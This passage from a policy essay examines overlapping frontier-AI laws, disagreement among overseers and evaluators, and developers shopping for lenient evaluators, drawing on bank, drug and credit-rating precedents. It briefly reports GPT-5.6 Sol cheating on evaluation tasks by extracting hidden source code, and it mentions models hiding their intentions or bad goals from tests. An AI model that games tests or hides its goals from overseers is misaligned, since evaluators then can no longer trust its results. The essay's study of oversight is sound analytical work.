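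Some of the burden in Europe would have fallen on manufacturers even if each had only one overseer. The legislators said that late technical standards and national authorities that were slow to start had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and they postponed the high-risk rules for that reason.

The EU avoids having 27 national supervisors for general-purpose models by giving the Commission sole responsibility for them. The July regulation extended this responsibility to many AI systems built on a model from the same corporate group. A frontier developer thus has one public supervisor for its models across the EU. This keeps costs down, but no second authority can catch what the Commission's AI Office misses.

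### One developer under three American laws

In the United States, California, New York and Illinois each have a law on frontier AI, and a large developer will normally have to obey all three. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, describes the laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. He calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

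The laws share most of their definitions. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three states have in effect set a national standard. The table compares a large developer's main duties. Its sources are the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois bill, and, for California, KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) and the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

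| Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a report with each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Send summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months | Every three months | Every three months |
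| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, to two offices |
| File a statement of ownership and contacts | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Pay a share of the state's costs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hire an outside auditor | No | No | Every year |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes, with monthly updates to the person reporting |

Developers hardly have to duplicate the two most substantial documents, the safety framework and the report on each new model. A safety framework sets out how a company identifies and handles catastrophic risks. New York and Illinois list the same ten topics for it to cover, so a developer can satisfy both by publishing one framework on its website. One report on each new model can also satisfy both states, and it can be part of the system card that large developers already publish. The three laws add little delay,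 because the developer can publish this report on the day it releases the model and none of the laws requires it to wait for approval.

The summaries of risk from internal use involve more duplication, because the developer has to send them to each state separately. Four summaries a year become twelve filings, unless the company and a state agree on another schedule. The eight extra filings take little time to send, but two more government offices then hold a confidential account of the company's weak points. New York and Illinois both exempt these summaries from public-records requests and restrict which officials can see them.

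After a critical safety incident, the developer has to notify four offices: California's Office of Emergency Services, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, and both the emergency management agency and the attorney general in Illinois. New York and Illinois require nearly the same facts: the date, the reason the event counts as an incident, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer that sends everyone the same report within 72 hours would also meet California's 15-day deadline, but its safety staff would have to spend time on the report during an emergency, when they are needed for more important work. If lives are in imminent danger, all three states also require the company to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

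The ownership statement is the clearest case of duplication. New York and Illinois require the same names, addresses, major shareholders and contact people on different schedules, and the second copy adds no information about a model's safety. The statement is also about the cheapest item on the list. Each state's administrative fee, by contrast, pays for running that state's own office. Every new state adds a bill, though each company's share falls as more companies qualify.

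Only Illinois requires an audit, so developers don't yet have to repeat it in the other two states. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, which was dropped during negotiations under heavy industry influence. If it had survived, a developer might have needed two audits of almost the same framework. Both states describe their duties as cumulative, so complying with another law doesn't excuse a developer from them, with exceptions for some federal rules.

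### The patchwork argument

Industry groups and free-market think tanks say that state laws like these form a patchwork that Congress should replace with one federal law. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) draws on experience with other digital technologies to argue that a patchwork is costly, confusing and self-defeating.

The argument begins with the claim that the laws conflict. Free State Foundation (2026) complains that their definitions, thresholds, deadlines and methods of enforcement vary. The three frontier laws have matching definitions and thresholds but different deadlines, agencies and penalties, so the complaint is only partly true of them, though it may be fair to state AI laws as a whole. The thresholds could also diverge, because KPMG notes that the states will review them every year and may change them.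 The Institute for Family Studies looked at state AI laws passed between 2023 and 2025 and found a growing consensus that could serve as a template for a federal law.

The Free State Foundation warns that a company could in theory face 51 laws on the same activity. More states could certainly pass such laws, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that also rely on published safety frameworks. But multiplying the cost of one law by 51 counts the shared work 51 times. With the invented figures from earlier, 51 matching laws would cost a developer $11 million, not $51 million. If each state required its own kind of framework, the developer would have to spend much of the $800,000 for shared work again in every state.

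A third claim is that small companies suffer most. PYMNTS reported that IBM and Meta said this about New York's original bill. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, replied that it covered only companies spending at least $100 million on training. Under the current laws, a start-up that uses someone else's model has no duties as a developer. One that trains a frontier model but earns less than $500 million a year must publish basic facts about the model and report critical incidents. It does not have to write a framework or hire an auditor. KPMG expects that the number of companies over the thresholds could rise quickly by 2030, which may strengthen the claim.

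Finally, opponents argue that a state imposes costs on people who never voted for its legislators. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), written for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, argues that many state bills impose costs outside the state that far outweigh the local benefits. It was written before California's bill became law and before New York narrowed its own. The comparison also leaves out the benefits to other states. If an incident report in Sacramento leads a company to fix a dangerous model, people in Ohio are safer too. A stronger objection is that the second and third reports of the same incident add less than the first, which is true unless the officials who read them notice different things.

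The patchwork argument is therefore strongest on forms and deadlines. The states could agree on a single incident form, a shared 72-hour deadline and one secure website that delivers each report to all four offices. The website could also take the quarterly summaries and the ownership statement. Each office would still decide for itself whether the incident was serious and what to do about it. A federal law that replaced the state offices would save somewhat more, but fewer offices would then read each report.

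However, a common form could make the overseers' mistakes more alike, because if it left out a question, all four offices would lack the same fact. For example, the list that New York and Illinois use doesn't ask whether the company's own monitors caught the problem, and a developer might not volunteer that they hadn't. The states should treat the shared form as a minimum and let each office ask its own follow-up questions. These would take up some of the staff time that the form had saved, but they wouldn't duplicate work if no other office had asked them.

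## When overseers reach different conclusions

Two state offices that receive the same incident report may disagree about how serious the incident was. Critics of having several overseers see such inconsistent verdicts as a drawback in addition to the paperwork. Supporters can reply that a second overseer isn't worth paying for if it always agrees with the first.

### Why two overseers disagree

Suppose one overseer concludes that a model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and another concludes that it could not. They may have asked different questions. If the first studied biology students and the second studied people with no training, both could be right.

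The overseers may also have asked the same question but used *different measurements*, such as a virology quiz and a trial with amateurs. To settle that disagreement, someone has to find out which test better predicts real harm.

Overseers can agree on every measurement and still reach different conclusions because they apply different thresholds. If both find that the model raises an amateur's chance of success from 1% to 2%, one may call the increase unacceptable and the other negligible. More testing won't settle this dispute, because they disagree about how much risk to accept.

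Overseers may also disagree because one of them has made a plain error, such as testing the wrong version of the model. This kind of disagreement is the easiest to resolve once somebody notices the error.

### How often independent overseers should disagree

Take two overseers that each miss a dangerous model with probability m, and let P again be the probability that both miss it. The first misses it while the second objects with probability m − P, and the reverse is equally likely. With the earlier formula for P, the probability that they disagree about a dangerous model is

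D = 2(m − P) = 2m(1 − m)(1 − r).

If two overseers each miss 20% of dangerous models, they disagree about 32% of those models when their errors are unrelated, 16% when the correlation is 0.5, and none when it is 1. Under a one-objection rule, in half of these disagreements the second overseer catches a model that the first had cleared. A policy that removed all disagreement between equally good overseers would therefore also remove the protection the second one adds.

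However, overseers may disagree often just because they are inaccurate, so a high rate of disagreement does not prove that they are independent. Two overseers that each miss about 9% of dangerous models, with unrelated errors, disagree on about 16% of them, the same rate as the pair with m = 0.2 and a correlation of 0.5. Together, the first pair would clear fewer than 1% of dangerous models, while the second would clear 12%.

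### Bank examiners with different thresholds

State-chartered banks in the United States have both a state supervisor and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Since the mid-1990s, the state and federal supervisors have taken turns examining many of these banks, every 12 or 18 months, because Congress wanted to spare banks two examinations in one year. Both supervisors follow the same rules and rate a bank from 1 (best) to 5. They alternate on a fixed schedule, so a consistent difference in their ratings must come from the examiners, not the banks' condition.

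Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, compared federal and state examiners' ratings of banks from 1996 to 2010. Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades, and 69% of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades. The average bank's rating therefore worsened after federal examinations and partly recovered after state ones. The true gap may be wider, since some banks seem to have tidied their accounts before federal examinations.

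The examiners differed most over the quality of a bank's management, where they have the most discretion. This suggests that they disagreed more because they applied different thresholds than because they had different facts. State supervisors were more lenient where local unemployment was high, apparently because they worried about the local economy. They were also more lenient where they were short of money and staff. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in the industry.

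Leniency went together with worse results. States with a wider gap between the two supervisors had more bank failures, and the assets of their failed banks sold at bigger discounts. A bank was also more likely to fail later if its examiners had differed more. Weak local economies might explain some of this by causing both leniency and failures. But after rotation began, supervision was also more lenient than it had been when federal examiners visited every time.

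The state supervisors' association, CSBS (2012), objected to an earlier draft of the study. It said that state and federal examiners share their findings and often take part in each other's examinations, so the study was wrong to treat the examinations as independent. If so, the gap is more striking, because the examiners would presumably differ even more if they didn't confer. CSBS also rejected the assumption that the harsher rating must be correct. This is fair, since a stricter examiner will also raise more false alarms, but the link with later failures suggests that the federal examiners often noticed real problems.

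Some of the harm probably came from the rotation itself. Each new rating replaced the last, so a lenient examiner could reverse a strict one's rating a year later. If the worse of the two latest ratings had applied instead, the same disagreements would have caused more false alarms but less delay in fixing weak banks. AI developers who have evaluators take turns to cut the cost of repeated testing would face the same danger.

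### When the measurements differ

The bank examiners at least shared a rating scale. Agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance do not. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies. The correlation between two agencies' ratings averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, while credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of about 0.99. (These are correlations between verdicts, not between errors, so they can't stand in for r.)

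To find out why, the researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and divided the disagreement into three parts:

- *Measurement* accounted for 56%. One agency might judge a company's treatment of workers by staff turnover, and another by the number of labour lawsuits against it.
- *Scope* accounted for 38%. One agency might count lobbying while another ignored it.
- *Weight*, meaning how much each category counts towards the total, accounted for only 6%.

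A shared list of topics would therefore have left more than half of the disagreement in place. The results were similar with a different set of categories and with data from another year. The researchers also found that an agency that rated a company well in one category tended to rate it well in the others. Similarly, an AI evaluator with a good general opinion of a developer might read an ambiguous transcript generously.

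AI tests can be just as sensitive to method. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public benchmarks. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that their scores on school mathematics problems initially differed. The US institute measured 96.4%, the British one 94.8% and Singapore's 89.9%. After sharing their code and reading the transcripts together, the three traced the gap to how their software extracted the model's answers and how much text it allowed the model to write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

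On a reading test, the US institute scored the model at 82.7, Singapore's at 77.5 and Britain's at 73.3. The US team had let the model reason step by step and had spent time improving its instructions, while the other two had given it basic instructions. No team had made a mistake. The US score was a better guide to what the model could do with help, and the others were closer to what a casual user would get. If a safety rule had set a limit of 80, only the US institute would have found the model over it.

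A single evaluator can also reach conflicting results from one set of transcripts. In June 2026 METR measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and the result depended on how METR counted those attempts.

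| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

Two evaluators with different rules about cheating could have published figures that differed by a factor of more than twenty, even if they agreed on everything the model did. METR reported all three figures and called none of them robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, relying partly on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI progress. A second evaluator with better long tasks, or tasks that were harder to cheat on, would have been useful.

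Overseers can also reach different conclusions because they use different graders. In a 2025 exercise by the same network of institutes, two AI models judged whether AI agents had behaved safely, and people reviewed their judgments. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, one AI judge differed from the human reviewers in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%. In most of the nine languages tested, the AI judges were more lenient than the reviewers because they overlooked details and inconsistencies. An evaluator that relies on an AI grader may therefore clear a model that an evaluator with human graders would object to.

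### Why drug regulators mostly agree

The European Medicines Agency and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review new drugs separately. When they compared their decisions on 107 applications from 2014 to 2016, they found they had agreed more than 90% of the time. After companies resubmitted applications or appealed, the agencies still differed on only two drugs, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. For generic drugs from 2017 to 2020, the FDA found 95% agreement. RAPS reported that the agencies agreed much less often about which drugs should get fast-track support.

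| Decision | Applications to both agencies | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a new drug (first decision) | 107 | Over 90% |
| Approve a new drug (final decision) | 107 | 98% |
| Approve a generic drug | – | 95% |
| Give fast-track support | 151 | 62% |

High agreement is less impressive when nearly every application succeeds. If two agencies each approved 95% of drugs at random, they would still agree about 90% of the time. The fast-track figures are a better test because the agencies turned down many requests. Both granted 42, both refused 51, and they split on the other 58. If each agency alone granted 29 of those 58, chance would have produced agreement about 50% of the time, so 62% is only a modest improvement. Fast-track requests come early in a drug's development, when there is little evidence. AI evaluators usually have little evidence too, so they will probably disagree more than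 drug regulators do about a finished application.

When the FDA and the EMA disagreed about approving a new drug, the most common reason was that they drew different conclusions about whether it worked. The second most common was that they had seen different data. Companies often applied to the FDA first, so the EMA sometimes had an extra trial or more mature results. The agencies can also analyse the same trials differently. *FDA first to global follow-on* examined 28 cancer approvals that the EMA made after the FDA, and found that in 19 the EMA relied on the same main trials as the FDA but differed in at least one part of the analysis.

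Lists of approved drugs make the conflict look much worse than it is, because a missing approval isn't always a refusal. Lau and Seifert (2025), in *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, counted 347 new drugs that both agencies approved between 2013 and 2023, 185 that only the FDA approved and 42 that only the EMA approved. Ding, Hopkins and Martin (2026), in *Discordance in orphan drug approvals*, found that 271 of 814 FDA approvals of treatments for rare diseases had no matching European authorisation by the end of 2023. The EMA had refused only nine of those 271. Companies had apparently never applied for most of the rest, perhaps because they expected too little profit in Europe.

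The same mistake is easy to make with AI evaluators. If one has cleared a model and another has published nothing, the second may have had doubts, or it may never have had access to the model. We can tell whether two evaluators disagree only from cases that both have judged.

The EMA partly credits the agreement on new drugs to closer cooperation since 2003, including joint working groups on subjects such as cancer and vaccines. The agencies still make their own decisions. Cooperation can help them correct plain errors and clear up misunderstandings, but it may also lead them to miss the same problems.

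### What a conflict costs and what it can expose

Conflicting verdicts can leave a developer unsure what to fix. Berg and colleagues argue that conflicting ESG ratings may lead companies to invest too little in improvement, or to focus on one agency's rating and neglect important problems it doesn't measure. AI developers could face similar conflicts. METR approved of OpenAI's decision not to train GPT-5.6 Sol to make its chain of thought look better, because such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. If another evaluator marked OpenAI down for the alarming reasoning this decision left visible, the company could not satisfy both.

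A conflict also lets each side quote the verdict it likes. In 2026 METR reviewed an Anthropic report which argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR agreed with that conclusion but did not think the report adequately supported it. Anthropic and a critic could each truthfully quote the part of the review that suited them. If one overseer had agreed with the conclusion and another had found the argument inadequate, a reader might never learn that the two verdicts were compatible. Some people would probably believe whichever overseer they already trusted, and others might decide that nobody knew the answer.

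METR agreed with Anthropic's reassuring conclusion but criticized the evidence for it. It objected to Anthropic's survey of how staff used the model because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report, but it was reassured by its own tests, among other things. Without METR's criticism, the public would have had a reassuring verdict and no warning about the evidence for it. This dispute was between an evaluator and a developer rather than two overseers, but a second overseer can expose a weak argument in the same way, even when it agrees with the first one's verdict.

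Singapore's maths score is an even clearer example. If its institute had been the only one to test Llama, it would have had little reason to doubt its result of 89.9%. The error did no harm on a school maths test, but a fault that hides part of a model's ability could lead testers to miss that the model can help with biological weapons. The three institutes found the fault because they got different answers and then looked for the reason. If each had only published its score, readers could not have told which of the three to trust.

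Most of the damage seems to come from unexplained disagreements, so it is worth looking for ways to explain and settle them without making the overseers more alike.

### Settling disagreements while keeping judgments separate

Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardizing ESG ratings, although making everyone use one method is the quickest way to avoid conflict. They argue that a standard rating would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could manipulate, and would discourage research into better measures.

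The institutes' network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has published a guide for outside evaluators. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using the same scoring criteria and graders when comparing models, but lets the instructions to a model vary with the purpose of the test. Using the same grader makes sense when one evaluator compares two models, because a difference in scores should not come from the grader. But two evaluators who want to check each other's work still need different AI graders. The guide also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so two evaluators could follow it exactly and still disagree about thresholds.

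A common reporting format does less to make overseers alike. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard list of things that every evaluation report should state:

- who the evaluators are
- what they tested
- how they tested it
- what access and resources they had
- how the developer chose them and who paid
- who reviewed the work

A reader who compared two such lists could often see whether the evaluators had asked different questions or used different measurements. The researchers scored 20 reports on frontier models from 2023 to early 2025, giving each item 0 to 2 points. Descriptions of what was tested averaged 1.25, while descriptions of access averaged 0.35 and those of selection and payment 0.15. Readers of most of these reports could not have known whether one evaluator found less than another because it had less access. A format like this standardises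 what overseers disclose but lets each choose its own tests. It is also cheaper than the shared evidence files that some forms of tiered review would need.

Overseers can also publish separate judgments of a conclusion and the argument for it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* gives each of Anthropic's main claims separate marks for the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information and whether METR agrees. For instance, METR agreed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was very low but not negligible, though it found significant problems in the reasoning. It was uncertain about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. METR also recorded which objections it had dropped or softened after Anthropic privately sent more information. If two overseers marked the same claims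 in this way, readers could see exactly where they disagreed.

For this to work, overseers must be free to publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR says that OpenAI's review did not alter its conclusions, but that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Drug regulators have an advantage here because both the EMA and the FDA publish the reasoning behind their decisions. That published reasoning supplied most of the information for the agencies' study of 107 applications.

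Overseers who confer before reaching a verdict may talk each other out of a correct objection. It would be better for each to record its verdict and reasons first, then share code and transcripts the way the three institutes did. Overseers should publish both their original and revised verdicts, so that outsiders can see whether an overseer changed its mind because of new evidence or because it was outnumbered.

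Some disagreements will remain after all this, especially those about thresholds, and someone will have to settle them. In European drug regulation, the European Medicines Agency gives an opinion, but Lau and Seifert note that the European Commission makes the legally binding decision. In AI, the developer often decides, and it has the most to gain from approval.

A deciding body doesn't need to be very accurate to be useful. With a miss rate of m = 0.2, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.5, two overseers both clear 12% of dangerous models and split on another 16%. They both object to 5.5% of safe models and split on 9%. If the body settled splits by tossing a coin, the system would clear 20% of dangerous models and stop 10% of safe ones, the same as a single overseer. If the body judged three-quarters of the splits correctly, the system would make fewer errors of both kinds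 than a single overseer, clearing 16% of dangerous models and stopping about 8% of safe ones.

That calculation assumes the body is as good at recognising dangerous models as safe ones. If it nearly always sided with the overseer that cleared the model, the arrangement would be close to a one-approval rule. The body should therefore publish its reasons too and have no stake in the model's release. It could save time by examining only the point in dispute, such as whether to count cheating as success.

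Someone must also decide what happens to the model while the overseers' disagreement is being resolved. When an EMA committee rejected the Alzheimer's drug Leqembi in July 2024, after the FDA had approved it, the manufacturers requested a re-examination and eventually won a favourable recommendation, as PharmaVoice reported. The drug remained unapproved in Europe while they waited. A frontier model, however, may already be in use inside the company when two overseers disagree about it. Without a rule for the waiting period, the company could keep using the model as if it had been approved.

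## When developers choose lenient evaluators

A developer that expects two overseers to disagree can avoid a split verdict by hiring only the one it expects to approve its model. A developer with more overseers to choose from is also more likely to find one that approves, so a policy of adding overseers to catch more dangerous models could lead to more of them being approved.

### When choosing an evaluator counts as shopping

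The term *forum shopping* comes from the courts, where plaintiffs sometimes file a case wherever the judges seem friendliest. A developer is forum shopping when it chooses an overseer or jurisdiction because it hopes for leniency.

A developer can have better reasons than leniency for choosing an evaluator. It might hire SecureBio because it needs people who understand viruses, prefer an evaluator that can start next week, or turn one down for storing confidential files carelessly. If it would have made the same choice between two equally strict evaluators, it wasn't choosing for leniency. Outsiders can seldom check this, because the motive is usually private and a lenient evaluator may also be quick and easy to work with.

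Shopping takes three forms:

- *Picking the evaluator*: the developer hires one with a reputation for mild reports.
- *Publishing selectively*: the developer hires several and shows the public only the favourable reports.
- *Moving to a lenient jurisdiction*: the developer changes where it operates or where it releases a model.

Suppose a strict evaluator misses 5% of dangerous models, a lenient one misses 35%, and their errors are unrelated. Their average miss rate is 20%, the figure used so far for a single overseer.

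| What the developer does | Dangerous models that end up with a clean report |
|---|---|
| Accepts whichever evaluator a coin toss gives it | 20% |
| Hires the lenient one | 35% |
| Hires both and publishes the better report | 38% |
| Proceeds only if both approve | Under 2% |

Selective publication works slightly better for the developer than picking the lenient evaluator, and it doesn't require knowing in advance which one is lenient.

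A developer can choose a lenient evaluator only if it can avoid the strict one. In *An Economic Analysis of Regulatory Overlap and Regulatory Competition*, Li distinguishes jurisdictions that compete for companies able to move, as American states compete for company registrations, from agencies that share authority over the same matter. Li found that the agencies controlling foreign investment in China had made themselves additional overseers rather than alternatives. An investor who has to satisfy all of them gains nothing from finding the most lenient, and faces delays and compliance costs.

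### How a one-approval rule reverses the value of independence

Under a one-approval rule, a single miss is enough to clear a dangerous model. With m and r as before, the probability that at least one of two overseers misses the danger is

2m − m² − r·m(1 − m).

With m = 0.2, this comes to 0.36 − 0.16r. Lower correlation now makes the result worse.

| Error correlation | Cleared if both must approve | Cleared if one approval is enough |
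|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 28% |
| 0 | 4% | 36% |

Each row adds up to 40%, so decorrelation lets through as many extra dangerous models under the lax rule as it stops under the strict rule. A dangerous model gets at least one pass 49% of the time with three independent evaluators and 67% of the time with five.

A developer looking for a lenient evaluator benefits when evaluators have different staff, methods and donors. Five independent evaluators give it five chances of approval, even if all of them are honest and equally careful, while five copies of the same evaluator would give it only one.

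The one-approval rule does block fewer safe models. If two evaluators each object to 10% of safe models and their errors are unrelated, both will object to only 1%. That might make the rule acceptable for a model whose worst failures are minor.

### What credit ratings show

Credit rating is a close precedent, because companies that sell bonds usually choose and pay the agencies that rate those bonds. In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009), the economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp modelled agencies that each give an honest estimate with some random error. The seller sees the estimates and publishes the most favourable one, and investors take that rating at face value. Published ratings are then too high on average, even though every agency is unbiased.

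A simple case shows the size of the effect. If two honest estimates have normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the higher one exceeds the truth on average by

σ·√((1 − r)/π).

The higher of two estimates is too high by 0.56σ on average when their errors are unrelated, and by 0.40σ when the errors have a correlation of 0.5. With three estimates whose errors are unrelated, the highest is too high by 0.85σ on average.

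Skreta and Veldkamp's main point was that sellers gain more by choosing between rating agencies when an asset is complex. Agencies nearly agree about a simple bond, so the choice gains the seller little, but they disagree more about a complicated bundle of mortgages. Frontier models probably resemble the mortgages in this respect. METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol show how far results can diverge, and *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports many open questions about the science of evaluation.

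The inflation depends on investors not allowing for the selection. Anyone who knew the seller had shown the better of two ratings could mark it down by the right amount. This is a good reason to make developers disclose how many evaluators they used.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), by Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro, drops the assumption that rating agencies are honest. In its model, an agency can overstate a bond's quality to win the fee, but risks losing its reputation later. Sellers can choose to buy only favourable ratings, and some investors are too trusting. Competition can then leave investors worse off than a single agency would, because sellers can shop around more easily. Agencies are also more likely to inflate ratings in a boom, when there is more business to win and less chance that an inflated rating will soon be exposed. AI evaluation is booming too, though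 careless evaluators may lose their reputations faster in a small field where everyone reads everyone else's reports.

The best-known test with real ratings is Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn's *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011). They studied the growth of Fitch, which became a serious rival to Moody's and Standard & Poor's from the late 1990s. Fitch gained more of the market in some industries than in others, so they could compare the two older agencies' ratings under larger and smaller increases in competition. Where Fitch's share was larger, the older agencies' ratings were higher, matched bond yields less closely and were worse at predicting default.

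That finding is uncertain, because Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang re-examined it in 2015 and attributed the link to differences between industries that had nothing to do with Fitch. Moody's and Standard & Poor's rated nearly all large American corporate bonds whether or not the seller wanted them to, so the result isn't quite about shopping for ratings. If Becker and Milbourn are right, competition can make evaluators more lenient even when clients can't avoid them.

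Evidence from complex financial products is more worrying for people who favor using several evaluators. In *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (2013), John Griffin, Jordan Nickerson and Dragon Yongjun Tang studied collateralized debt obligations, which are bundles of loans or bonds divided into layers by risk. They found that top-rated layers rated by both Moody's and Standard & Poor's defaulted more often than those rated by only one, even though investors had paid more for layers with two ratings. The agencies had apparently adjusted their ratings to match each other's, so the second rating was not really independent.

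### Banks that changed supervisor

An American bank can change its supervisor by changing its charter, the licence under which it operates. State and federal examiners' ratings differed consistently, so a bank could predict which examiners would be more lenient.

A firm's motives for choosing a supervisor are usually hidden, but the large mortgage lender Countrywide left a record. In 2007 it moved its bank to the Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency funded by fees from the firms it supervised. According to the US government's *Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011), Countrywide had noted in an internal 2005 paper that this agency was less intrusive than the Federal Reserve and rarely carried out long on-site examinations. Countrywide nearly failed within a year of moving, and Bank of America bought it in 2008. The move probably did not cause the near-failure, since the bad loans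 mostly resulted from earlier decisions, but it put a lenient supervisor in charge when strict supervision might still have reduced the losses.

Countrywide wasn't the only bank to switch supervisors. Binyamin Appelbaum reported in the Washington Post in 2009 that at least 30 banks since 2000 had escaped federal action by switching to state supervision. Marcelo Rezende, an economist at the Federal Reserve, found in 2014 that supervisors rated incoming banks more favourably than similar banks they already supervised, which suggests that supervisors were competing for business.

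Most switches may still have been harmless. Richard Rosen's *Is Three a Crowd?* (2003) examined banks that changed their main federal supervisor in the 1980s and 1990s. On average, they later earned more without a greater risk of failure, as would be expected if their new supervisors understood their business better. However, the study period ended before the mortgage boom, and averages can hide a minority of banks that switched to escape trouble.

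In 2010 Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision and largely barred banks from changing charter while under a serious enforcement order. The rule was well aimed because it let banks switch regulators for expertise or convenience but stopped them when their most likely motive was to find a more lenient one. A similar rule for AI would forbid a developer to replace an evaluator that had an unresolved objection. The developer could bring in a second evaluator, but both reports would count.

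### The Gujarat experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting factories have to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The factories used to choose the auditors and pay them directly. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 factories over two years, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). For a random half of the factories, the rules changed in four ways:

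- The experimenters assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central pool paid every auditor the same fee, high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Engineers from independent agencies re-measured a random sample of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, so the auditors seem to have known what reading a factory needed to pass. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met a limit. The factories they audited then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest ones made most of the cuts.

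The experiment shows that the whole package worked, but not how much each part contributed. Assignment, central payment and re-checks began together, so random assignment might have achieved almost everything, or almost nothing without the re-checks. The bonus can't explain any improvement in the first year because it started later. Auditors who had been doing cheap, careless work may also have improved simply because the fee now covered the hours a proper audit takes.

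Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time and reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so better auditors don't explain the result. This is encouraging for AI, which has too few evaluators to replace them. No factory got a second full audit. The re-checks added a small amount of independent scrutiny at random, which cost far less than duplicating every audit.

However, AI evaluations are harder to re-check than smoke readings. An engineer can climb the chimney and find out whether the reading was right. If an evaluator concludes that a model would never sabotage its developer, a re-checker can rerun the tests and reread the transcripts but has no comparable way to find out whether the conclusion is right.

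### Who chooses AI evaluators, and who controls what they publish

Much like Gujarat's factories before the experiment, AI developers choose their own private evaluators and in some cases pay them. Even METR, which takes no money from frontier developers, needs their permission to see unreleased models and internal records. An evaluator can't do its work without this access, so the threat of losing it can encourage leniency much as a fee does.

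Whether developers can report results selectively depends partly on who controls publication. In September, Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be free to publish their main findings without Anthropic editing them, and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. But according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), both companies were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Reuters cited two people familiar with the talks, who said the companies feared that embedded evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One said the measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

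The fear is reasonable, since an embedded team may see how a company trains its next model. But that information can also matter for judging risk, and another person with experience of such dealings told Reuters that this leads to arguments and redactions. A ban on working for two developers at once would also make each evaluator depend on a single client, so it would have more to lose by displeasing that client.

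Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that until at least 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over publication, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved beyond that position by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before decide their own methods, findings and publications. Firms new to its models, however, must get its approval for their reports until they have more experience. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports. It said that it usually removes secret details and that evaluators can say when the cuts were large.

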